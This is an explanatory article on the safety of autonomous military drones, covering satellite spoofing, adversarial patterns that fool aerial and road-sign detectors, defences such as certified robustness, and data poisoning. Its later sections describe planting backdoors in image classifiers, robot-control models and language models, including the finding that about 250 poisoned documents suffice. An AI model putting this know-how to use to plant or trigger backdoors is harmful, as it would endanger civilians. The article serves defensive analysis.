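Some of the drones may have been able to search for targets themselves. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, told the Latvian broadcaster LSM that long-range drones contain early forms of artificial intelligence and search for targets that their makers have programmed into them. He thought the oil tanks at Rezekne might have resembled a target in Russia. Jānis Garisons, a former senior Latvian defence ministry official who now runs a company that makes sea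 drones, suggested much the same. According to Lasi.lv, he explained that engineers can load pictures of a target from several angles so that the drone can recognise it without a radio link. The drones' navigation might have failed at Rezekne while their target recognition kept working.

Kyiv Post reported that two drones crashed near the same depot on successive days. The theory would explain this, but so would steering by an adversary. Latvian officials had no direct confirmation of either explanation, and Garisons said he could not be certain.

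If the theory is right, the false or missing position did more harm than drift alone would have, because the drone left the area where its target picture was reliable and matched it to the first similar object it found. Under the directive, a drone that attacks anything resembling the terminal its operator selected is acting autonomously.

### Comparing the sensors

Software can catch many false fixes by comparing the satellite position with the inertial estimate. The two always differ a little, so the software checks whether they differ by more than their ordinary errors can explain. If those errors are independent, the typical difference is √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors.

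Suppose the patrol drone's inertial estimate has an uncertainty of 10 metres and the satellite fix has one of 5 metres. The combined uncertainty is √(100 + 25), or 11.2 metres. If a false signal moves the satellite position 60 metres from the inertial one, the disagreement is 5.4 standard deviations (60 ÷ 11.2). Software that tolerates up to three standard deviations will reject the fix. But if the drone has flown for some time without satellite signals and its inertial uncertainty has grown to 100 metres, the combined uncertainty is 100.1 metres. The same 60 metres is now only 0.6 standard deviations, so the software accepts the false fix.

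| Inertial uncertainty | Combined uncertainty | A 60 m disagreement, in standard deviations | Largest disagreement accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 11.2 m | 5.4 (rejected) | 34 m |
| 30 m | 30.4 m | 2.0 (accepted) | 91 m |
| 100 m | 100.1 m | 0.6 (accepted) | 300 m |
| 1,000 m | 1,000 m | 0.06 (accepted) | 3,000 m |

The last row matters most for the market town. A single false fix cannot move the drone's computed position by three kilometres when the inertial estimate is fresh, but it can once the inertial uncertainty reaches a kilometre. The check is weakest after a long loss of signal, which is also when the drone most needs a new fix, so the first fix after an outage needs a stricter check than the formula provides.

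A stricter limit causes more false alarms. If the errors follow the normal distribution, about one genuine fix in 370 differs from the estimate by more than three standard deviations, which at one check a second means a false alarm about every six minutes. A limit of five standard deviations reduces this to about one every 20 days of flying, but with the fresh estimate it lets through shifts of up to 56 metres instead of 34.

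The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent, but in many designs they are not, because each satellite fix that passes the check is used to correct the inertial estimate. A false fix that passes therefore adds error to the estimate used to check the next one, and small shifts can add up without an alarm. Designers can keep a separate inertial estimate that satellite fixes never correct, though it drifts faster. Even when the check raises an alarm, it shows only that the two sensors disagree, and the drone needs a third to determine which one is wrong.

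### Authenticated signals, antennas and cameras

Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, offers the public a defence against spoofing. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) adds a digital signature to the data the satellites broadcast, so that an equipped receiver can check whether the data are genuine, as GPS World's *Galileo OSNMA authentification service now operational* explains. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* dates the start of the initial service to 24 July 2025. The service is free to use, and many receivers need only new software, according to the European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2025).

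IALA, a marine navigation organisation, published *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication OSNMA*, which notes that the service makes spoofing easier to detect but does not prevent it or protect against jamming. In July 2026, the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) still listed authentication of GPS data as a future enhancement. A signature on the data shows who composed the message but does not verify when the signal arrived, which the receiver uses to calculate its position.

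A second service, which authenticates the signal used to measure distance, should narrow this last gap. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025), internal tests with encrypted signals began on 3 December 2025, and the plan was to encrypt the relevant signal on all Galileo satellites during 2026.

Even perfect authentication would only reduce spoofing to jamming. A receiver that discards every false signal may have no signal left, so the drone has to estimate its position from its own motion. This is still much better than accepting false signals, because the software can treat its position estimate as unreliable. But authentication would not necessarily have kept the drones out of Finland, since lost signals and wind could have been enough to take them there.

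An array of directional antennas can resist jamming by combining its signals to reduce what it receives from the jammer's direction. This works because satellites are overhead, while most jammers are near the ground. The array can also expose a spoofer, because genuine signals arrive from many parts of the sky, while one transmitter's false signals all arrive from the same direction. But an array of four antennas can in principle suppress only about three sources, and a strong enough jammer can still get through. Arrays also add weight and cost, which matters for a drone that its owner expects to lose.

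Navigation by terrain or camera does not use radio. Garisons describes drones that read the surface below them and compare it with a stored map. The accuracy of such a position does not decline with time, so it can restore a consistency check that drift has ruined. If the patrol drone's inertial uncertainty has reached 100 metres but a camera gives its position to within 15 metres, the false fix 60 metres away stands out again at 3.8 standard deviations.

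Cameras and satellite receivers fail for different reasons, so they work well together. Fog, darkness and snow can defeat a camera, and open water has almost no features to match against a map. The strayed drones met several of these conditions, since some crossed the Gulf of Finland and others came down on or near frozen lakes in March. A drone already far off course may also have left the area its map covers. If the drone at Rezekne carried a terrain sensor, as Garisons thought possible, the sensor did not keep it on course.

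### What counts as safe over a town

No combination of these defences guarantees an accurate position, so designers must decide what a drone does when its position estimate is poor. For the patrol drone's missiles, the decision is fairly easy and follows the US directive's rule on breaking off engagements. If the nearest house is 300 metres outside the marked zone, the drone should hold its fire once the standard deviation of its position error exceeds 100 metres, because an error of three standard deviations could then lead it to place the house inside the zone. This lets anyone with a jammer stop the drone from firing, so the depot's guards have to be ready to do without it. That risk is reasonable, because an undefended depot is preferable to a strike on the wrong building.

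Flying is harder to make safe than holding fire, because a drone cannot simply stop in the air. It needs a position estimate to return to base or to land in an empty field, and the field must be wide enough to allow for the error in that estimate. If the uncertainty is 100 metres, a drone aiming for the middle needs a field at least 600 metres wide to be nearly sure of landing inside it. If the uncertainty is one kilometre, the field must be at least six kilometres wide, and there may be none that size near a town. The drone should therefore turn away early, while its position estimate is still roughly right.

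Designers cannot separate the two decisions in a one-way attack drone, because the aircraft is the weapon. They could keep the charge unarmed until several sensors confirm that the drone is near its target, but a falling drone can still kill, and an unexploded charge endangers whoever finds it. At least one of the four drones in Finland was able to explode far from anything it was meant to hit.

The authorities on the ground face a similar choice. The Estonian military stressed that its allies had identified the drone by sight before they fired on 19 May, and Latvia's defence minister said that the decision to shoot in June followed a check that nobody below would be in danger. Such a check does not remove the risk. Cyprus Mail reports that after an attempt to bring down a drone over northern Lithuania during the alerts of 11 November, pieces of a NATO missile turned up on the ground. Herem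 adds that anti-aircraft guns cannot fire in every direction, because the rounds fall back to the ground.

Fronda's *Trzy drony nad Łotwą. Wojsko podało szczegóły przelotu* reports that the authorities let a drone that crossed all three Baltic states, apparently the one of 11 November, fly on because they feared for civilians below. It left Estonia without hitting anything there, but the authorities could not have known that it would.

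## Mistaking civilians for targets

A drone with an accurate position fix can still attack civilians if its software mislabels what the camera shows. At Rezekne, the drone's software may have mistaken the Latvian oil tanks for a target in Russia. Nothing suggests that anyone had disguised the tanks, but an adversary can deliberately alter an object to cause this error.

### From image to label

A computer represents a colour image as three numbers for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1. A learned classifier is usually a neural network, a program that multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces one score for each label. Training adjusts the weights until the correct label gets the highest score on most example images.

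The software then converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the score for label i. Suppose the patrol drone's classifier gives a pickup truck a score of 4 for "armed vehicle", 2 for "farm truck" and 0 for "ambulance". The percentages are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6, so the drone reports an armed vehicle with about 87 per cent confidence. The percentages add up to 100 even if the object is none of the three, so a combine harvester would still get one of these labels, possibly with high confidence.

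A detector finds and labels objects. It draws a box around each candidate, scores the box, and reports only the boxes that score above a threshold, commonly 0.5.

A label given with 87 per cent confidence has an 87 per cent chance of being right only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 87 of every 100 labels with this confidence are correct. Designers can check calibration on test images, but the result holds only for images like those in the test.

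### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental targeting program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed it at a slant. When the program then had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, almost directly above them, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

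No adversary was involved, and Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account does not show which caused the failure. It also omits how many images the program was given. Simpson's 25 per cent figure described a test, though Military Times has since called it accuracy "in real conditions".

The usual remedy is to collect more varied images. Companies that build self-driving cars can do this more easily because they can photograph pedestrians from any angle, whereas an army may have very few pictures of an enemy's missiles. Conditions also change during a war, and Colijn and Podar (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that classifiers become less accurate when, for example, soldiers get new uniforms. They offer no test results, but this is the same kind of mismatch between training and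 use that Simpson described.

Better recognition would not prevent every mistake of this sort. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a strike on a school that US investigators thought American forces had probably carried out. The military had missed a database note identifying the building as a school. Even a classifier that labels a building correctly may be unable to detect who is inside.

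### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a learned classifier gives a wrong answer. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, give the standard definition. The adversary looks for the change δ that solves

max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to δ ∈ Δ.

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and f is the classifier. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Δ is the set of changes the adversary is allowed to make, such as all changes too faint for a person to notice, or any change within a small patch. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, since the adversary could replace a picture of a farm truck with a picture of a tank.

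An adversary who wants a drone to attack civilians needs one particular wrong answer, so they minimise the loss for the false label "armed vehicle" rather than maximising the loss for the correct label "farm truck". This is usually harder than causing just any error, because many wrong labels would not help the adversary.

Faint changes can have a large effect because a network adds up many numbers. Suppose, as a simplification, that the lead of one label over another is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value moves by 0.004 in the harmful direction, the lead changes by about 6 (150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004). That would reverse the two-point lead that "armed vehicle" had over "farm truck", although 0.004 is about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. Random changes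 of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the lead by less than 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why a classifier can cope well with random noise and still fail against an adversary.

An adversary without access to a drone's internal systems can only change what its camera sees, not the image data. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks notes that people in the field call this "passive hacking", because the attacker changes the system's surroundings rather than the system. A pattern put on a vehicle to fool the drone must still work once printed, in changing light and as the camera moves, and one pattern usually has to work in many different views.

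This last requirement greatly weakens attacks. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated attacks on aerial images of vehicles in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. When they tailored a separate pattern to each of 24 images, all 24 attacks succeeded, but a single printable pattern designed to work on every vehicle succeeded in only 10 of the same images. Attacks on single images are therefore poor evidence of what a pattern on a roof can do.

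### Hiding targets and creating false ones

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a study of road-sign recognition, distinguishes hiding attacks, which stop a system from detecting a sign, from appearance attacks, which make it mistake another object for a sign. In war, a hiding attack might keep a tank off a drone's list of targets, and an appearance attack might add a farm truck to it.

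Appearance attacks are the more obvious danger to civilians, but hiding attacks can endanger them too. If a patrol drone counts the civilians near a target before it fires, a pattern that hides a bus makes the count too low. A similar pattern might hide a red cross from software that looks for protected emblems.

Researchers have shown both effects in physical tests, but on different objects. They have hidden ordinary cars in aerial tests and made cars detect nonexistent signs in road tests. None of the aerial tests described here made a civilian vehicle look like a military one.

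### Patterns on car roofs

Wang and colleagues attached printed patterns to the roofs of cars in a street under a fixed overhead camera. The average confidence of an undefended car detector fell from 0.83 to 0.01. The confidence of a detector with extra training on images from the same street fell from 0.96 to 0.38, below the usual detection threshold.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report results for three cars seen from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. Patterns on the roof reduced the detector's score to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal in a side street, and to between 21 and 75 per cent in a car park. Patterns on the ground around the car had been the most effective in digital tests, but in the side street they reduced the score only to 43 and 75 per cent of normal. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors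 in placement spoil a pattern on the ground, while one on the roof moves with the car.

The two studies may not be independent, because both may draw on the same recordings. Wang and colleagues took their street images from earlier research, and Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. Some of the measurements may therefore be several years old.

Shrestha and colleagues' physical test had a very different result. They put printed patterns on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances equivalent to heights of about 20 to 50 metres. The detector found the car in all 21 images. If a pattern works with probability p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which drops below 5 per cent only when p is above 13.3 per cent. The test is so far compatible with the 12.1 per cent success rate that the researchers found in simulation.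 The 13.3 per cent limit also treats the images as independent, but they show only seven separate poses, and seven independent failures would rule out only rates above 35 per cent. One pattern did work at closer range, outside the heights the researchers meant to test.

The same study shows why attack rates need to be compared with a control. In its simulations, the patterns made four detectors miss between 2.9 and 6.8 per cent of the vehicles they would otherwise have found. A plain object of the same size caused between half and nine tenths of this effect by covering part of the vehicle. Woo and Lee's digital tests included such a comparison, and the pattern's design clearly mattered. A random pattern on the roof reduced the score by 29 per cent, while the best adversarial pattern reduced it by 73 per cent.

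In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the attack's success rate against a program that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle fell from 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. A drone that flies higher is therefore harder to deceive in this way, unless it carries a sharper camera.

Based on these results, a printed pattern can probably hide a car from some detectors at low altitude. None of the studies tested a military system, so how often the pattern would work against one is unknown.

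### False signs on the road

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Ma, Wang and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for appearance attacks in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They printed images that looked like advertisements or street art and filmed them from different distances and angles and in different light. On average, the recognition software detected the intended sign in 83.3 per cent of frames, though the false stop sign worked in less than half of the frames at night. When the researchers drove two commercial cars past their images, ten times in each scenario, the cars displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of the runs. Only 21 per cent of the 121 people surveyed thought the image showed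 a real sign.

Hiding real signs from commercial cars has proved harder. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested three earlier hiding attacks on four car models. Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car (6.7 per cent) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because the code was not public, which may explain part of the difference.

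They also found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, so a pattern meant to hide a sign from such a car must work the whole time the sign is in view, while one meant to create a false sign needs to work only once.

A drone that stores labels would have the same weakness. Suppose the patrol drone looks at a farm truck 60 times, has an independent 5 per cent chance each time of labelling it "armed vehicle", and keeps that label once assigned. The chance of at least one wrong label is 95 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Requiring the label in more than half of the looks would prevent almost all strikes caused by random errors of this kind, but it would not stop a pattern that works 83 per cent of the time, because the errors would no longer be independent.

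It is uncertain how far the road-sign results apply to weapons. Road signs are easy to imitate because they are flat, have standard designs and face the driver. An armed pickup has no standard shape and looks different from every side. But an adversary might not need a sophisticated pattern, since a dummy gun on a farm truck could deceive both the drone and its operator.

### How many alarms are wrong

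When lawful targets are rare, even an accurate recogniser can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the patrol drone observes 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are lawful targets. Its software detects 95 per cent of the targets and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the other 990 vehicles. On average this gives 9.5 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones, so 51 per cent of alarms are false.

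In general, if t is the share of objects that are lawful targets, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are wrong is

(1 − t)f / (td + (1 − t)f).

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
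| 47.5% | 1% | 4.75 | 9.9 | 68% |

An appearance attack uses patterns or decoys to raise the false-alarm rate. If the rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the share of alarms that are wrong rises from about half to 84 per cent. In the last row of the table, a hiding attack conceals half of the real targets. The number of false alarms stays the same, but they now make up two thirds of all alarms. An operator who judges the software by its recent alarms would find it less reliable, even though the danger to civilians has not increased.

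The share of wrong alarms depends heavily on where the drone is. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were lawful targets, as might happen near a front line, only about 1 per cent of alarms would be wrong at the same 95 and 1 per cent rates. If an army tests its drones on a range full of military vehicles and then uses them beside a public road, a far larger share of alarms will be wrong than it expected, even if the software works as well as it did in the test.

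A human operator can keep an alarm from leading to a strike. Military Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company it spoke to leaves the final decision to an operator, because the risk to civilians would otherwise be too high. This helps only if the operator does not simply accept the software's label.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to include attacks in the training. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training solves

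min over θ of the average of [max over δ ∈ Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

For each training image, the inner step finds the most harmful change allowed, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the classifier still gives the right answer.

The procedure is slow and needs a lot of data, and it protects only against changes similar to those in Δ. It can also make the classifier worse on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy drops of up to 20 per cent, and a detector whose overall performance on clean images fell by 36 per cent. When they tried adversarial training themselves with fewer than 1,000 images, it was unstable and produced poor results.

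Their own, simpler method is to place a patch of random pixels on the middle of each car in the training images and black out everything except the cars, so that the detector learns to ignore patches and rely on the vehicle rather than its surroundings. With this training, the detector's average confidence fell only from 0.92 to 0.75 when the researchers put the printed patterns on real cars. Digital patterns designed against the improved detector reduced it to 0.62, and the strongest variant to 0.48, just below the usual threshold.

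The method has drawbacks, some of which matter for civilians. Blacking out the backgrounds at first made the detector report cars that were not there, and the researchers had to add another training stage with ordinary images to remove these false alarms. In blurred images without any attack, the improved detector's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a conventionally trained one.

Wang and colleagues aimed to stop a model from failing to detect cars and did not address its mistaking them for something else. To protect civilians, a designer would also need to train the model on correctly labelled farm trucks and buses with patterns on them. This training would not remove a hidden trigger that someone had planted in the model.

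### Agreement between sensors

A drone can also require two different sensors to agree before it raises an alarm. If each has a 95 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, both will detect 90 per cent of the targets and both will mislabel 0.01 per cent of the other vehicles. In the example with 1,000 vehicles, the drone would raise 9.0 correct alarms and 0.1 false ones, so about 1 per cent of alarms would be wrong.

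An adversary who can deceive both sensors removes most of this benefit. If five farm trucks carry a disguise that works on both, about 36 per cent of alarms are wrong.

Pairing a daylight camera with a heat camera gives the patrol drone some protection, since a printed pattern changes a vehicle's colours but has much less effect on its heat. But the heat camera helps only if it can distinguish a target from a civilian object. A farm truck and an armed pickup have equally warm engines, so the heat camera may show a vehicle without providing any evidence that it is armed. Two classifiers that use the same camera are even less independent, because a pattern that fools one often fools the other. Ma and colleagues designed their false stop sign against one detector, and it also worked on six others, in 64 to 100 per cent of frames.

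### Abstention

Abstention means that the software declines to give a label when it is too uncertain. A drone that abstains holds its fire and asks for help or keeps watching. Designers can derive the required level of certainty from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If a wrongful strike costs C_w, a missed target costs C_m and p is the probability that the object is a lawful target, striking has the lower expected cost only when

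p > C_w / (C_w + C_m).

If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, p must be above 99 per cent. An alarm from a single sensor in the example has only a 49 per cent chance of being right, and even two independent sensors that agree fall just short, at 98.9 per cent. Some people would object to weighing civilian lives against missed targets at all, and the law sets limits that do not depend on this calculation. The formula still shows that a confidence threshold of 0.5, which is reasonable for counting cars, is much too low for a weapon.

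However, p must be a real probability. The Air Force program would have passed any threshold below 90 per cent while being wrong three times out of four. An adversarial pattern can also produce a wrong label with high confidence. The drone therefore needs grounds besides low confidence for refusing to label an object. It can refuse when the viewing angle, height or light is outside the range covered by its training, which would probably have caught the Air Force failure. It can also refuse when the label changes from one moment to the next. Woo and Lee recommend this check for consistency over time, along with calibration and the use of several detectors.

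### Certified robustness

The evidence for the defences so far comes from tests, and a new attack may defeat them. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer for a given image.

The best-known method is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and takes the most common label as its answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, the answer cannot change as long as the altered image is within a distance R of the original, where

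R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32 (0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28)). A visible patch of 50 by 50 colour pixels contains 7,500 values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a distance of about 43 (0.5 × √7,500), or 135 times the radius. Covering such a patch at the same probabilities would require a σ of about 34. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would leave nothing of the picture.

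More computing does not solve this. The software can only estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which raises the radius to only about 0.62. Wang and colleagues consider smoothing impractical for video because it needs thousands of calculations per frame. In their tests, smoothing also performed poorly against patches, including random ones.

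A certificate proves that the label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If the classifier already mislabels a farm truck as an armed vehicle, smoothing may certify that small changes to the image will not correct the mistake.

### Certificates against patches

Patch-specific certificates apply to any change an adversary makes within an area of limited size. Many work by masking parts of the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of at most 50 by 50, nine overlapping masks of 110 by 110 pixels are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The software labels the image once with each mask and compares the labels.

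At least one of the nine answers does not depend on the patch, because its mask hides the patch. If a farm truck without the patch would be labelled "farm truck" under every mask, no patch of this size can change all nine labels to "armed vehicle". A drone that fires only when all nine answers are "armed vehicle" therefore cannot be deceived in this way about that truck. An adversary can still use a patch to make the answers disagree and so prevent a strike on a real target, but this failure is less harmful to civilians than a mistaken strike on them.

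*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists PatchCleanser, which provides robustness certificates for any image classifier, and ObjectSeeker, which provides them for object detectors against patches that hide objects. *CertMask* (2025) seeks the most efficient set of masks.

The guarantee holds only if the designers' assumptions about the patch are correct. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that certified defences depend on a preset size and number of patches, and Wang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker fails against several patches or a large one. A mask of 110 by 110 pixels also covers about a quarter of the image, so it may hide a small truck completely. The nine answers will then disagree even without an attack, and the drone will abstain unnecessarily.

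Danks thinks that there will almost certainly be some way to trick a complex weapon, and that designers should aim to make doing so more trouble than it is worth. A masking certificate makes it measurably harder, because an adversary has to cover more of the vehicle than the certificate allows. The certificate does not apply if someone repaints the whole truck or fits it with a large dummy gun.

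## Tampering with training data and models

An adversarial pattern exploits a weakness that a classifier already has. Someone with access to the classifier before the drone enters service can add a new one, usually by data poisoning, which means altering the examples from which a model learns. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, a flaw that appears only when the input contains a trigger the adversary chose. The patrol drone's classifier might label ordinary trucks correctly for years, but label any truck with a yellow stripe on its roof "armed vehicle".

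Poisoning can harm a model without creating a backdoor. For example, false labels on photographs of farm trucks can make the drone worse at recognising farm trucks everywhere, which ordinary tests have a good chance of revealing. Someone with access to the finished model can also create a backdoor by editing its weights directly instead of poisoning its training data.

An adversary can deceive a drone at the moment of use without access to its software, but must find a pattern that works on a classifier they may never have seen. Planting a backdoor requires access to the training data or the model months or years earlier. The trigger can then be a plain object that would not mislead an untampered classifier, so guards at a depot would have no reason to suspect it. A farmer carrying a similar object could set off the backdoor by accident.

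An enemy army might prefer a backdoor that hides its tanks from the drone. This would leave the depot undefended but would not aim the drone's missiles at anyone.

### The supply chain of a learned model

Few manufacturers train a recogniser from scratch. They usually take a base model that someone else has trained on a very large, general collection of images, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of labelled pictures for their task. The patrol drone's classifier would pass through five stages, and different people could tamper with each.

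| Stage | Who could alter it | What the army can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Whoever supplies or hosts them, including strangers if they come from the web | All of them, if the set is small |
| Labels | The contractors who label the images | A sample, by labelling it again |
| Base model | Its developer, or an intruder at the site that distributes it | The weights, but seldom the training data |
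| Fine-tuning | The manufacturer's engineers and cloud provider | The training records, if the manufacturer shares them |
| Updates | Anyone who can publish or install a new version | Differences in behaviour from the old version |

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find ways to detect backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of weak points in the AI supply chain. Large public datasets are sometimes spread over many servers, and a server can change hands without the people who download the data noticing. The security firm Wiz gained access to private models on the AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face. According to a Chinese news report, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model.

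None of these examples involved a hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues know of no such trigger in use outside research, and tests with TrojAI's detectors revealed no coordinated attack on models from public repositories. These findings are only mildly reassuring about weapons, because armies do not put their models in public repositories and an unused backdoor causes no harm that would reveal it.

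### How few poisoned examples are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested researchers' long-held assumption that an adversary would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The documents linked a trigger phrase to gibberish, so that a model with a working backdoor would write normally until the phrase appeared.

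The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Earlier work had assumed shares such as 0.1 per cent, which for these models would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

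Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that developers give a language model before release. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

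If the required number of poisoned examples is fixed, random inspection works much better on small datasets than on large ones. Suppose that 250 of 100,000 photographs are poisoned and an inspector checks 1,000 at random. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned photograph is 92 per cent (1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰). If the collection held 100 million photographs, the chance would be 0.25 per cent. An army can therefore check the pictures it uses for fine-tuning much more easily than the data behind its base model. The inspector must also recognise a poisoned photograph, but Reese and colleagues describe earlier research in which no individual poisoned image looked suspicious.

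### Backdoors in models that control robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into a robot's movements. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared backdoors in three such models on simulated tasks. As with the patrol drone, spoiling the robot's work was easier than directing it. Backdoors that only spoiled the task or forced the gripper open succeeded, on average, 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the method. A backdoor that made the robot carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker succeeded 58.4 per cent of the time, ranging from 10 to 100 per cent across sets of tasks. This backdoor worked half the time on a real robot arm.

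Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, studied whether a backdoor in a base model survives when an unsuspecting user fine-tunes the model on clean data. Backdoors planted by older methods mostly did not survive. In one widely used model, three of these methods had success rates of 8 to 32 per cent after fine-tuning, while the researchers' new method still reached 95 per cent. On a real robot arm, the new method reached 79.8 per cent, compared with 36.6 per cent for the only older method they reported in that test.

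In the simulations, the tampered model completed about 3 per cent of its tasks when the trigger was in view, compared with 95 per cent for an untampered model. Without the trigger, the tampered model completed 95.0 per cent and the untampered one 96.4 per cent. A user who tried only ordinary tasks could easily overlook a gap of 1.4 percentage points, especially without an untampered copy for comparison.

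Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the robot fails at its task. Their 79.8 per cent attack success rate therefore doesn't show that an attacker could choose what the arm did, and it can't be compared with the 50 per cent that Li and colleagues measured for chosen movements.

### From language models to target recognition

Many kinds of model can learn a hidden rule alongside their ordinary task. TrojAI's testers planted backdoors in models that classify images, detect objects, process text, play simple games and look for malicious software. Numerical results from one kind of model are much less likely to hold for another. Reese and colleagues found that a detection method that worked on images often failed on language until its developers substantially reworked it.

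The figure of 250 documents comes only from text models and is not an estimate for a drone's classifier. A classifier learns from far fewer examples, which people have usually labelled, and training normally goes through the same pictures many times. Studies of models that process images tend to report the percentage of training data poisoned rather than the number of examples. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, poisoned 5 per cent of the training data when it compared training strategies. That would be 5,000 examples in a set of 100,000, but the choice of 5 per cent does not show that 250 would fail.

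Evidence from object detectors applies more directly to the drone. *DETOUR* (2026) reports a backdoor that a mug can trigger from different positions, distances and viewing angles. Printed adversarial patterns are less reliable under these changes of view, so a backdoor could be the more dependable attack for someone with access to the training process.

Results from a 2024 competition, which Reese and colleagues reproduce, suggest that natural objects can also make poor triggers. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier. Small pictures pasted into the image triggered the backdoors 92 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 18 to 43 per cent for natural objects in the scene, such as a fork or a chair. But a drone that keeps every label it assigns needs to be fooled only once. If a trigger works 30 per cent of the time, ten independent looks give a 97 per cent chance of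 at least one false label (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

None of these studies used a military recogniser. They support the view that someone with access to the training could plant a backdoor in one, but they don't show how many images that would take or how often the backdoor would work.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Li and colleagues describe training on poisoned data as learning two tasks at once. If a share α of the examples is poisoned, training minimises

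(1 − α) L_clean + α L_poisoned,

where the two L terms are the average losses on clean and poisoned examples. The model can make both terms small because the trigger separates the two kinds of example. It need not lose accuracy on ordinary images, so a high score on such images is no evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

A test could still reveal the backdoor if the trigger appeared in it by chance. If the yellow stripe occurs in one scene in 100,000, the chance that n independent test scenes contain it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

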